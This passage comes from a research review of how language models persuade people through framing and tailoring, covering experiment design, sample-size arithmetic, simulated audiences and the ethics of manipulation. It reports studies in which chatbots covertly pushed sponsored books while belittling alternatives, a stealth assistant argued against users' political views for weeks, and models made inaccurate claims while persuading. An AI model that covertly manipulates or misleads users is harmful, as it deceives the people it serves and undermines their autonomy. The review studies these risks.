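A model can also adapt to how someone reacts during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the headset sent the model data on their heart rate and pupil size. Participants didn't know this until halfway through the session.

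While the sensing was hidden, people rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale with sensing than without it. They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. These effects are large, but a sample of 24 leaves a lot of uncertainty about their size.

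The bodily signals may not have been responsible. When Wei and colleagues turned the sensing off, they also removed the instructions to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt to it. Those instructions alone may explain why the model was more persuasive with sensing on. The model also asked questions in 68% of its replies with sensing and 92% without, and a model that keeps asking questions may seem less convincing than one that makes a case.

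In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all of the model's replies when it had both the signals and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. This offers some support for using the signals, but replies with a visibly different style may not be more persuasive, and the model could adopt a confident tone without correctly identifying anyone's emotions. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether the person's own signals matter.

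After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Disclosure may have made them more sceptical, but the informed conversations always came last, so participants may also have been tired or used to the model's style.

### What carries over to gain and loss frames

A model can change much more of a message when it tailors to personality than when it only chooses a frame. An ad for an extravert could show the phone at a party, while an ad for an introvert could promise a quiet evening with music, which is a different reason to buy the phone. A well-matched gain/loss pair gives both readers the same reason in different words, so the effects of personality matching are probably a poor guide to what a model could achieve by choosing a frame for each person.

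In one study, people rated gain-framed messages about exercise higher than loss-framed ones. In another, they rated negative statements higher than positive ones on most climate themes. Neither study measured behaviour or compared messages that differed only in frame. These results are too weak to overturn decades of research on messages written by people, which found a near-zero average difference in persuasiveness between the two frames. They also leave open the possibility that loss-framed messages written by models are unpopular but just as persuasive.

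The case for having a model match the frame to a person's regulatory focus is even weaker. In both the exercise trial and the 2024 experiment, the estimates were in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for other kinds of tailoring is stronger. Models can write in a style that suits a personality trait, and people with that trait often prefer those messages, especially when the prompt specifies the main content. But when tailored messages are compared with good generic ones, and the outcome measured is money or a political attitude, the added benefit has ranged from undetectable to a fraction of a cent.

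## How should a model's framed messages be tested?

A sound test randomly assigns people to see either one message from a set of matched gain/loss pairs or no message, then measures what they do. It needs thousands of people because the average difference between the frames is small. Persuasiveness ratings, automatic scores and simulated audiences cost much less, but none of them reliably identifies the more effective message in a matched pair.

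### Building and checking the messages

The sender should decide how to select messages before seeing any of them. One way is to ask the model for 60 pairs, discard pairs whose messages differ in facts, tone, length or reading level, and draw the test messages at random from the rest. The sender should keep or discard each pair as a whole. If an editor keeps the ten best loss-framed messages and the first ten gain-framed ones, a difference in results could come from the quality of the writing rather than the framing.

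The sender should also save the prompt, the model's version and the final texts. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out that companies can change or retire a model without notice. Other researchers then can't repeat the work.

Next comes the frame check. Two or more coders, who know neither the intended frames nor the purpose of the study, label each message as gain, loss, mixed or neither. They should see the messages one at a time in random order, because two halves side by side give the contrast away. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

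κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 95% of messages and each uses "gain" and "loss" equally often, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.90. Their labels also have to match the intended frames, since two coders can agree and both be wrong. *Testing a TheoRY-inspired MEssage ('TRY-ME')*, the plan for a Canadian trial, included a similar check. About 15 psychologists who didn't know how the two messages had been written would judge which theoretical ideas each one reflected, with half seeing one message first and half seeing the other first.

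O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that it is a mistake to verify a message feature by asking participants about it, as many researchers do, because the feature is a fact about the text. One message can be longer than another even if readers don't notice, and the same is true of a difference in framing. Readers' reactions, such as fear, are still worth measuring as possible explanations of an effect.

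Extra questions in the main experiment can also distort its results. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* explains that they may change how people read the messages or reveal what the researchers expect. The researchers therefore checked their materials beforehand on a separate group of 81 people.

### Why one pair is not enough

With only one pair, a researcher can't separate the effect of the frame from the quirks of two texts. Suppose the true difference between frames averages 0.06 standard deviations but varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.05. That second figure is an assumption. The uncertainty about the average is then roughly

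SE² = 0.05² / (number of pairs) + 4 / (number of people)

An 80% chance of detecting the average requires an SE of about 0.021. With 50 pairs, that takes about 9,800 people, and with 20 pairs about 12,000. With five pairs, no number of people is enough, because the first term alone is too large.

Language models are useful here because generating 50 message pairs takes little more work than generating one. But pairs generated from the same prompt may resemble each other, so the result applies to messages of that kind rather than to gain and loss frames in general.

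### Who should read what?

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Gain frame with loss frame | The frame matters on average |
| Either frame with no message | The messages have an effect |
| Matched frame with mismatched frame | The trait affects which frame works better |
| Matched frame with a generic message | Tailoring beats sending everyone the same thing |

The group that sees no message can be smaller than the others. Tappin and Hewitt (2024) estimate in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* that a typical message about COVID-19 vaccination shifts survey answers by 0.10 standard deviations. If 8,720 people read framed messages, a no-message group of about 860 gives an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of that size.

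In a test of tailoring, researchers should measure the trait before participants read any message, because a message could change their answers. They should compare the tailored messages with the best generic message available, usually the one with the frame that works better on average, because beating a weak generic message would be little evidence that tailoring helps.

Tests should measure behaviour wherever possible, such as whether people book an appointment or complete a form. Asking the same people about their attitudes and intentions would help to explain the results.

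### How many people does it take?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.06, O'Keefe and Jensen's average for prevention | 4,360 | 8,720 |
| d = 0.167, Gallagher and Updegraff's average for prevention behaviour | 565 | 1,130 |
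| d = 0.30, the average for frames matched to the person | 175 | 350 |

Many of the studies in earlier sections had between 60 and 200 participants. A study that splits 200 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. With 60 people, the difference would have to be 0.72 for the same chance. Both are more than six times the average difference between the frames, so a nonsignificant result from a study of this size provides almost no evidence about whether the frame matters.

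Tests of rare behaviour can require even more people. The gap between the two frames in the British organ donation trial was 0.2 percentage points, and detecting a gap that small takes about 110,000 people per page.

### Why testing a trait takes far more

To find out whether a trait changes the effect of the frame, researchers have to compare two differences. They estimate the gain frame's lead among, say, promotion-focused readers, estimate it again among everyone else, and subtract one from the other. Each lead comes from only half of the sample, and subtracting them adds their errors together. The result has twice the standard error of the overall difference between frames, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people:

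total = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 126 / δ²

where δ is the difference between the two leads. If the gain frame leads by 0.09 in one half and 0.03 in the other, δ is 0.06 and the experiment needs about 35,000 people.

Under the most optimistic assumptions in the earlier section on matching, one half of the audience is at 0.36 and the other at −0.24, so δ is 0.60 and about 350 people would be enough. If the trait instead correlates 0.3 with people's responses to the frame, as in that section's main illustration, the study would need 13,700 people. A study of 200 people can reliably detect δ only if it is 0.79 or more, and would have only about a 56% chance of detecting the effect even under the optimistic assumptions.

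Showing that tailoring is worthwhile can be harder still. In that main illustration, choosing the frame by trait added just 0.005 standard deviations over sending everyone the gain frame. A direct comparison of the two policies would need about 630,000 people per group. But 84% of people get the gain frame under either policy, so most participants would add nothing to the comparison. Researchers could instead measure the trait in everyone and randomise only the other 16%, among whom the loss frame does better by about 0.03 standard deviations. That would take about 16,000 people per group, which means screening around 200,000.

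### Choosing a message takes fewer people than proving a difference

A campaign that has to send one of two messages can choose the one that scores higher in a test, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. If the true difference between the messages is 0.06 and 450 people read each, the experiment has only a 15% chance of a significant result. But the higher-scoring message will be the better one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

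Tappin and Hewitt calculated when such a pretest pays for itself. Their typical campaign has a budget of $105,000, and testing reduces the amount left for sending the message out. They assumed a cost of $1,000 per message and $0.75 per survey respondent.

| Pretest | Change in the campaign's impact, best guess | Change if messages differ little and surveys predict poorly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 messages, 900 people | +4% | −2% |
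| 7 messages, 4,500 people | +8% | −8% |

The larger pretest costs about $10,400, including $7,000 to produce the messages. Using a language model to write short texts would save most of that $7,000, so a larger pretest would put less money at risk.

The weakness of survey testing is that its results may not predict how messages perform in real campaigns. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess is that a message's effect in a survey correlates 0.5 with its effect in a campaign, and they say the evidence for this is thin. If effects follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 means that even if a survey measured effects perfectly, the better of two messages in the survey would also be better in the campaign only two times in three. They propose testing the same large set of messages in a survey and in the field at the same time, which would measure the correlation directly.

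### Why people's ratings are a weak guide

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is easier than measuring whether it persuades them. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message that people rated as more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of the comparisons, which was not significantly better than chance.

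People who rate a message as more persuasive also tend to have more favourable attitudes and intentions afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.41 in one meta-analysis. Defenders of these ratings cite this correlation, but it compares people, and a sender needs to compare messages. An invented example with six readers shows how ratings can predict differences between people without predicting which message works better.

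| Message | Three readers' ratings (out of 7) | The same readers' intentions (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 |

Ratings and intentions have a correlation of 0.45 across the six readers. But message B produces stronger intentions than A (5 against 4) despite its lower average rating (4 against 5), so a sender who relied on ratings would choose the less persuasive message.

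This can happen because a rating partly reflects the person who gives it. A smoker who already plans to quit is likely to find most anti-smoking messages convincing, and is also more likely to quit whichever one they read. Across 35 studies in which O'Keefe could rank messages both ways, the average correlation between the rankings was −0.05, effectively zero.

Studies of tailoring and framing often rely on such ratings anyway. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* compared gain and loss frames and tested whether personal traits predicted the response. It measured that response by agreement with three statements, such as that the message made smoking seem unpleasant. *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* measured intentions as well. One of its three groups of smokers rated the targeted message as more effective, but the message made no significant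 difference to their intentions to quit.

### Benchmarks and indices that score the text

Some software scores a message without any readers. Developers usually train or test it on a benchmark, a collection of texts with recorded human responses. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persuasion Index* that the type of response varies. Some benchmarks record which of two arguments people found more convincing, others whether someone reported changing their mind, and others how far attitudes shifted between two surveys. The first kind measures perceived effectiveness, so even software that predicted it perfectly would share that measure's weakness. A high benchmark score is more useful if the benchmark measures attitude change on a similar subject.

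The index itself takes a different approach. It describes a text on 15 dimensions drawn from theories of persuasion, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using 55 smaller features that software detects with word lists and rules. Many features get a score of

1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches per 100 words give 0.63, and eight give 0.98. The formula suits long arguments better than text messages. In a 20-word message, a single match counts as five per 100 and raises the score from 0 to 0.92.

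The index's impact dimension covers both projected gains and projected losses, so well-matched gain-framed and loss-framed messages could get the same score. This makes the index a poor way to choose between the two messages, but a sensible way to check that they differ only in frame. If the loss-framed message scores much higher on urgency, for example, the two probably differ in other ways too. The scores describe only the wording and don't show whether a claim is true.

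### Simulated audiences

In a simulation, researchers give a language model a message, a survey question and a description of a person, and record its answer as if that person had replied. They repeat this for many descriptions and compare the average answers across messages.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, about as good as human forecasters or better. The correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain it. It was lower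 in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions side by side, but still comparable to experts'.

A campaign's task is closer to predicting the results of a megastudy, and choosing a frame is even harder. Suppose the true effects in a set of experiments have a standard deviation of 0.15. Predictions that correlate 0.85 with them will typically miss by about 0.08, even after correcting for overall bias, which is more than the 0.06 difference between the frames. The errors for two nearly identical messages may partly cancel, but nobody has shown that they cancel enough to identify the better frame.

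*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included a framing task, a choice about an epidemic described as lives saved or lives lost. Simulated people reproduced the direction of the human result in this and two other foreign-policy tasks when they decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. But the epidemic task resembles the disease problem, which was probably in the models' training data, so success on it is little evidence that simulations would predict how people respond to a new pair of messages on sunscreen.

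### The "synthetic persuasion paradox"

Simulations also tend to overestimate effects. According to Bickley, the effects GPT-4 predicted for the 70 experiments were about twice as large as the real ones. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, found a much larger gap between predicted and real effects when they tested chatbots and fixed texts that encouraged greener behaviour.

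They began with 15,000 simulated interactions and used the results to choose four of seven persuasion strategies. They then tested these on 1,200 real Americans, 1,200 simulated people based on their profiles, and 1,200 simulated people with invented profiles. The table gives changes from before to after, as percentages of each scale.

| Participants | Support for climate policies | Sustainable consumption | Reported behaviour on single-use plastic |
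|---|---|---|---|
| Real | +1.4 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Simulated from real profiles | +5.0 | +13.9 | −20.9 |
| Fully synthetic | +10.1 | +24.6 | −16.6 |

The messages moved the artificial participants a great deal and the real ones hardly at all, which Doudkin and colleagues call the "synthetic persuasion paradox." Using real profiles reduced the exaggeration on the first two outcomes but didn't remove it. The result in the last column is odder, because the artificial participants revised their answers about their use of plastic, which can't have changed during a short conversation. The real participants' answers stayed the same.

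The study offers no evidence that the artificial participants ranked the strategies correctly, as they could have if they had exaggerated every strategy's effect equally. Across the four strategies, the synthetic and real groups' support for climate policies after the intervention had a correlation of −0.91. With only four points, this isn't significant and is only weak evidence that the ranking was reversed. Real people never saw the three rejected strategies, so the study also can't show whether the simulation discarded the right ones.

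### Realistic answers can hide wrong effects

Checking that a simulation's answers look like those of real people may not show whether it can estimate a message's effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on 11 climate interventions with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small models predicted individual answers about as well as standard regressions did, with errors of around 25 percentage points compared with 23. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (0.10).

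Tuning a simulation for realism could make its estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added example answers from similar people to the prompt, individual predictions improved, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. For one model's predictions about environmental action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points.

The models were worst at predicting behaviour. Belief in climate change and environmental action correlated at only 0.11 among real people, but at 0.39 among one model's simulated people. When the researchers reversed the interventions' arguments, predicted attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but predicted actions did not move consistently. If reversing an argument doesn't reliably change a model's predictions of behaviour, changing "if you do" to "if you don't" is unlikely to do so.

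These findings also affect how to read attempts to build better simulators. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies excluded from training, the best model's answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before finetuning. This improvement in realism doesn't establish that the model is any better at predicting the difference in effect between two messages.

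Tailoring is also a problem, because it depends on interactions between a message and a trait. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

Most of these studies used models from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may do better. A sender who wants to use a newer model would have to test it on experiments that its training data can't have included.

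### When is a substitute good enough?

A substitute for human readers is good enough for screening when the candidates differ a lot, a mistake would do little harm, and the sender will test the remaining messages on real people. For example, a simulated audience could be used to cut 60 pairs to 20 by flagging confusing or unconvincing ones, provided the sender drops both messages in a pair together. If the sender filtered gain-framed and loss-framed messages separately, the model's bias toward one frame would affect which messages people eventually see. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend simulations for finding treatments worth testing.

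Substitutes are not good enough for choosing between matched frames, deciding who should get which, or predicting behaviour. They are also risky for planning sample sizes. If a simulated effect is twice the true one, the formula above will give a quarter of the sample size needed.

Simulated answers can also supplement human ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, set out when this makes an experiment more precise. In one common method, the researchers simulate the real participants and a much larger group of similar people, then calculate

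estimate = human effect − λ × (simulated effect among the participants − simulated effect in the larger group)

The simulation's bias cancels out because it appears in both simulated effects. The weight λ depends on how well the simulation predicts individual answers, and falls to zero if it doesn't predict them at all. If predicted and real answers correlate at 0.3, the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.06 falls by at most 9%, from 8,720 to about 7,900.

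Before relying on a simulator to choose frames, a sender should check how often it picks the better message in gain/loss pairs already tested on people. About 50 pairs would be enough to distinguish a simulator that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss. Such pairs are hard to find because it takes thousands of readers to know which message is better, and very few pairs have had that many.

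## How much does framing add to the harm persuasive models can do?

Choosing between a gain frame and a loss frame probably adds little to the harm a persuasive model can do. No experiment has measured this directly, because researchers comparing models' persuasive strategies haven't included matched gain and loss versions. Research on human-written messages gives a rough estimate of one percentage point, in conversations that shift attitudes by about ten. Supplying more facts, true or false, adds more. Playing down the alternatives may also matter more, though it counts as framing only in the looser sense of selective emphasis.

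### Are models more persuasive than people?

Early studies suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02 (g is d with a small correction for sample size) in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, but 12 comparisons are too few to show why.

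Seven of the 12 studies tested a single written message, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one of the studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about two to four points on a 101-point scale, about as much as messages by ordinary people did. Readers thought whoever wrote the models' messages was better informed, more logical and less inclined to tell stories.

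Newer models did better in conversation, even against skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and professional canvassers. On British policy issues, the canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them 5.9 points more. Debaters who had practised against the AI with a coaching tool still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate test with a £1 bonus, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 7p, and AI raised it by 21p.

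Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the coached debaters took nearly two minutes to write 59 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and ended up level with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

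This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the restriction also changed length and speed, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The models were also told to persuade with information, so the experiments can't show how well they would have done by other means. For the charity appeal, the AI was told to explain what a donation would achieve. That resembles a gain frame, but there was no loss-framed version to compare it with.

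### What makes a model persuasive?

The best comparison of persuasion methods is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with a model. They randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions, either to use a particular strategy or simply to be as persuasive as it could.

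| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
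| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |

A conversation shifted attitudes by 10.6 points in total when the model was told to use facts. The small effect of personalisation is consistent with the tailoring experiments described earlier. The study's closest test of framing was an instruction to appeal to the reader's moral values, which is a choice of argument rather than framing. That instruction shifted attitudes less than just telling the model to be persuasive.

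O'Keefe and Hoeken's average difference between gain and loss frames is r = 0.016, or a d of about 0.03. If we assume that answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the gain frame would add about one point over the loss frame, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.1 points. A sender who would otherwise have chosen a frame at random gains only half the difference. On this estimate, the frame adds less than half as much as the instruction to use facts. But the average comes from human-written messages, most of them short. A model that kept to one frame through a conversation with dozens of claims might have a larger effect, or readers might stop noticing the wording.

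The methods that make models more persuasive can also make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so falsehood didn't seem to be what persuaded people. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when their partner made false claims. Someone could therefore come away from a persuasive conversation with many false beliefs, whichever frame the model used.

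These rankings apply to attitudes and may not hold for behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour. The modest advantage of gain frames appears in measures of prevention behaviour, so framing could rank higher in a comparison based on what people do, though no such comparison exists yet.

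### Could a small shift in belief bring a large gain?

*Information Design With Large Language Models* gives a theoretical reason not to dismiss small effects. It models a sender who influences someone in two steps. First the sender chooses a framing, such as a clothing brand's slogan, which sets the customer's starting belief about the products. Then the sender gives a signal that depends on the facts, such as a bigger discount on some products than on others. The customer updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule and decides whether to buy.

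The paper shows how much the first step can matter with an example about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's description reverses the two groups, but its figures work only this way round.) A judge who starts from the true rate and hears a recommendation to convict puts the chance of guilt at

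0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5) = 49.6%

and acquits. If the prosecutor's choice of language nudges the starting belief from 33% to 33.3%, or exactly one third, the answer becomes 50% and the judge convicts. The conviction rate jumps from zero to about 66%.

The jump is so large because the judge was already very close to convicting. An audience usually has a spread of beliefs. If many judges had starting beliefs spread evenly between 20% and 50%, the same nudge would move only about 1% of them past the threshold for convicting, and the conviction rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A frame can therefore decide the outcome for a few people and still have almost no effect on average, which is consistent with the experiments.

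The prosecutor could also get nearly the same result without framing, by recommending conviction for 49% of innocent defendants instead of 50%. That would persuade the original judge, and the conviction rate would again be about 66%. The framing was valuable only because the prosecutor couldn't change the recommendations. Someone who controls both the wording and the information, as a chatbot's operator often does, may gain little from the wording.

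The best framing is hard to compute when the information is fixed, as the section on writing messages explained. This offers little protection against misuse, because the difficulty comes from searching an enormous range of possible framings. A sender with a short list, such as one gain frame and one loss frame, can work out the result of each and pick the better one. Predicting how each framing will change people's beliefs is harder, but a sender who can also adjust the information can leave a margin for error, so that small mistakes only slightly worsen the sender's result.

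### What evidence is there of misuse?

Much of the evidence about health falsehoods concerns what models can produce. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models wrote false health stories for particular demographic groups, with invented patients and scientific references. In one study, researchers produced 102 misleading articles on vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. In another, 697 participants were more likely to believe false tweets written by GPT-3 than false tweets written by people.

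Baydili and colleagues found little evidence connecting AI-generated falsehoods with lasting changes in behaviour or with clinical harm. An earlier randomised study found that misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, but it didn't test AI-written text. Baydili and colleagues also cite research in which a story's positive or negative emotional tone affected how well people spotted false health news. Tone and frame often go together, and this research doesn't separate their effects.

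The evidence about pressure selling is better because researchers have measured choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 e-book readers each choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most of the readers.

| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book |
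|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot hid its aims. The labels did not significantly change what people chose. But the books were inexpensive and participants weren't spending their own money, so the effect could be smaller for a costly purchase.

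This experiment offers the strongest hint that framing in the broad sense can do harm. The models praised sponsored books lavishly and added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this belittling. Salvi and colleagues let the models choose their tactics, so they can't be sure that the belittling caused the choices. The models also wrote roughly 67 more words about each sponsored book, so readers got more information as well as a different slant.

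A third route is to produce many variants and keep whichever works best. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change someone's mind most. Sending the reply it chose added 2.3 points with open models but only 0.6 with commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were more alike. Bai and colleagues had people pick the best of five model-written messages. The chosen messages did 0.9 points better than unselected ones, a difference just short of statistical significance.

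A simple formula shows why more variants bring diminishing returns. If the variants' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the sender's scores correlate ρ with those effects, picking the top scorer out of k adds on average

ρ × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is how far the best of k random draws from a standard bell curve typically lies above the mean. It is 1.16 for five variants, 1.63 for 12 and 2.51 for 100. Going from 12 to 100 variants therefore adds only about half as much again. Better scores or more varied messages can help just as much.

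Testing could also make the frame matter more than its average effect suggests. The effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.17, as described earlier, so a sender who always knew which frame would persuade more could gain about 0.07 standard deviations over choosing at random, or two points on the 100-point scale used above. The sender would need about 540 readers per message to reliably detect a difference of 0.17, and would have to repeat the test for each new topic.

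### Why are the effects so hard to find in the world?

The best test so far suggests that chatbots would struggle to change public opinion covertly, even if a single conversation can shift attitudes by ten points. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

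Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would correspond to a swing of about one percentage point and the open conversation to a swing of about 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give the assistant more chances. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who had such a conversation, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Their conversations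 contained much less about basic income, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they guarantee a conversation that rarely happens otherwise. Pushing harder also has a drawback, since even their restrained assistant struck people as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid study. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again five to ten months later.

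Still, an effect of 1.9 points after so long could matter, as could a one-point swing in a close election. The covert assistant was also a cautious attempt at persuasion. It relied on instructions alone, although further training can make a model more persuasive, and it mentioned basic income at most once in a relevant session. People may also trust a familiar assistant more. In a five-day trial with 992 people, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. The study didn't test whether these changes made the assistant more persuasive.

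Both sides can be right, because the opportunity to persuade depends on the subject. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but everyone who uses a shopping assistant wants to discuss products, and a patient who asks about a vaccine gives a dishonest sender a chance to persuade them. Velez and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their sample. When they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had comparable instructions to favour one side, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The field experiment is therefore good evidence about covert political persuasion, but weak evidence about selling or health advice.

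A model also has more chances to slant a frame than to slant an argument. Whenever a user asks what to do, it can put its answer in a loss frame without bringing up a new subject. Nobody has tested whether weeks of such answers would change people's decisions, or whether users would notice.

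## When does framing become manipulation, and what do the rules say?

Choosing a gain or loss frame for a true message is manipulation only if the frame creates a false impression or the sender picks it to exploit a weakness unrelated to the advice. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of manipulation, and the law is much narrower than most of their definitions. The EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only when significant harm is at stake, so it would hardly ever apply to an ordinary gain- or loss-framed message.

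Three invented messages, all loss-framed and all easy for a language model to write, help to test the arguments.

1. A clinic texts its older patients: "If you skip your flu vaccine, you'll be more likely to end up in hospital this winter."
2. An insurer's chatbot infers that a customer is anxious and tells her, "If you died without life insurance, your children could lose their home." Calmer customers get a gain-framed version.
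3. A shop's chatbot says, "Only two left. Order tonight or you'll miss out." The warehouse is full.

### The case for choosing a frame freely

One defence of framing is that nobody can avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes how this argument arose in debates about nudges, which are subtle influences that steer people's choices without restricting them. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and even if she gives both, she has to start with one. If some frame is inevitable, it seems odd to call the choice of frame manipulative.

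In reply, the encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, answers that Jones should bump people in a way that harms nobody. If a doctor can't avoid manipulating a patient, the manipulation is equally wrong with either frame, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The doctor should therefore pick the frame that steers the patient towards what the patient wants, such as staying alive.

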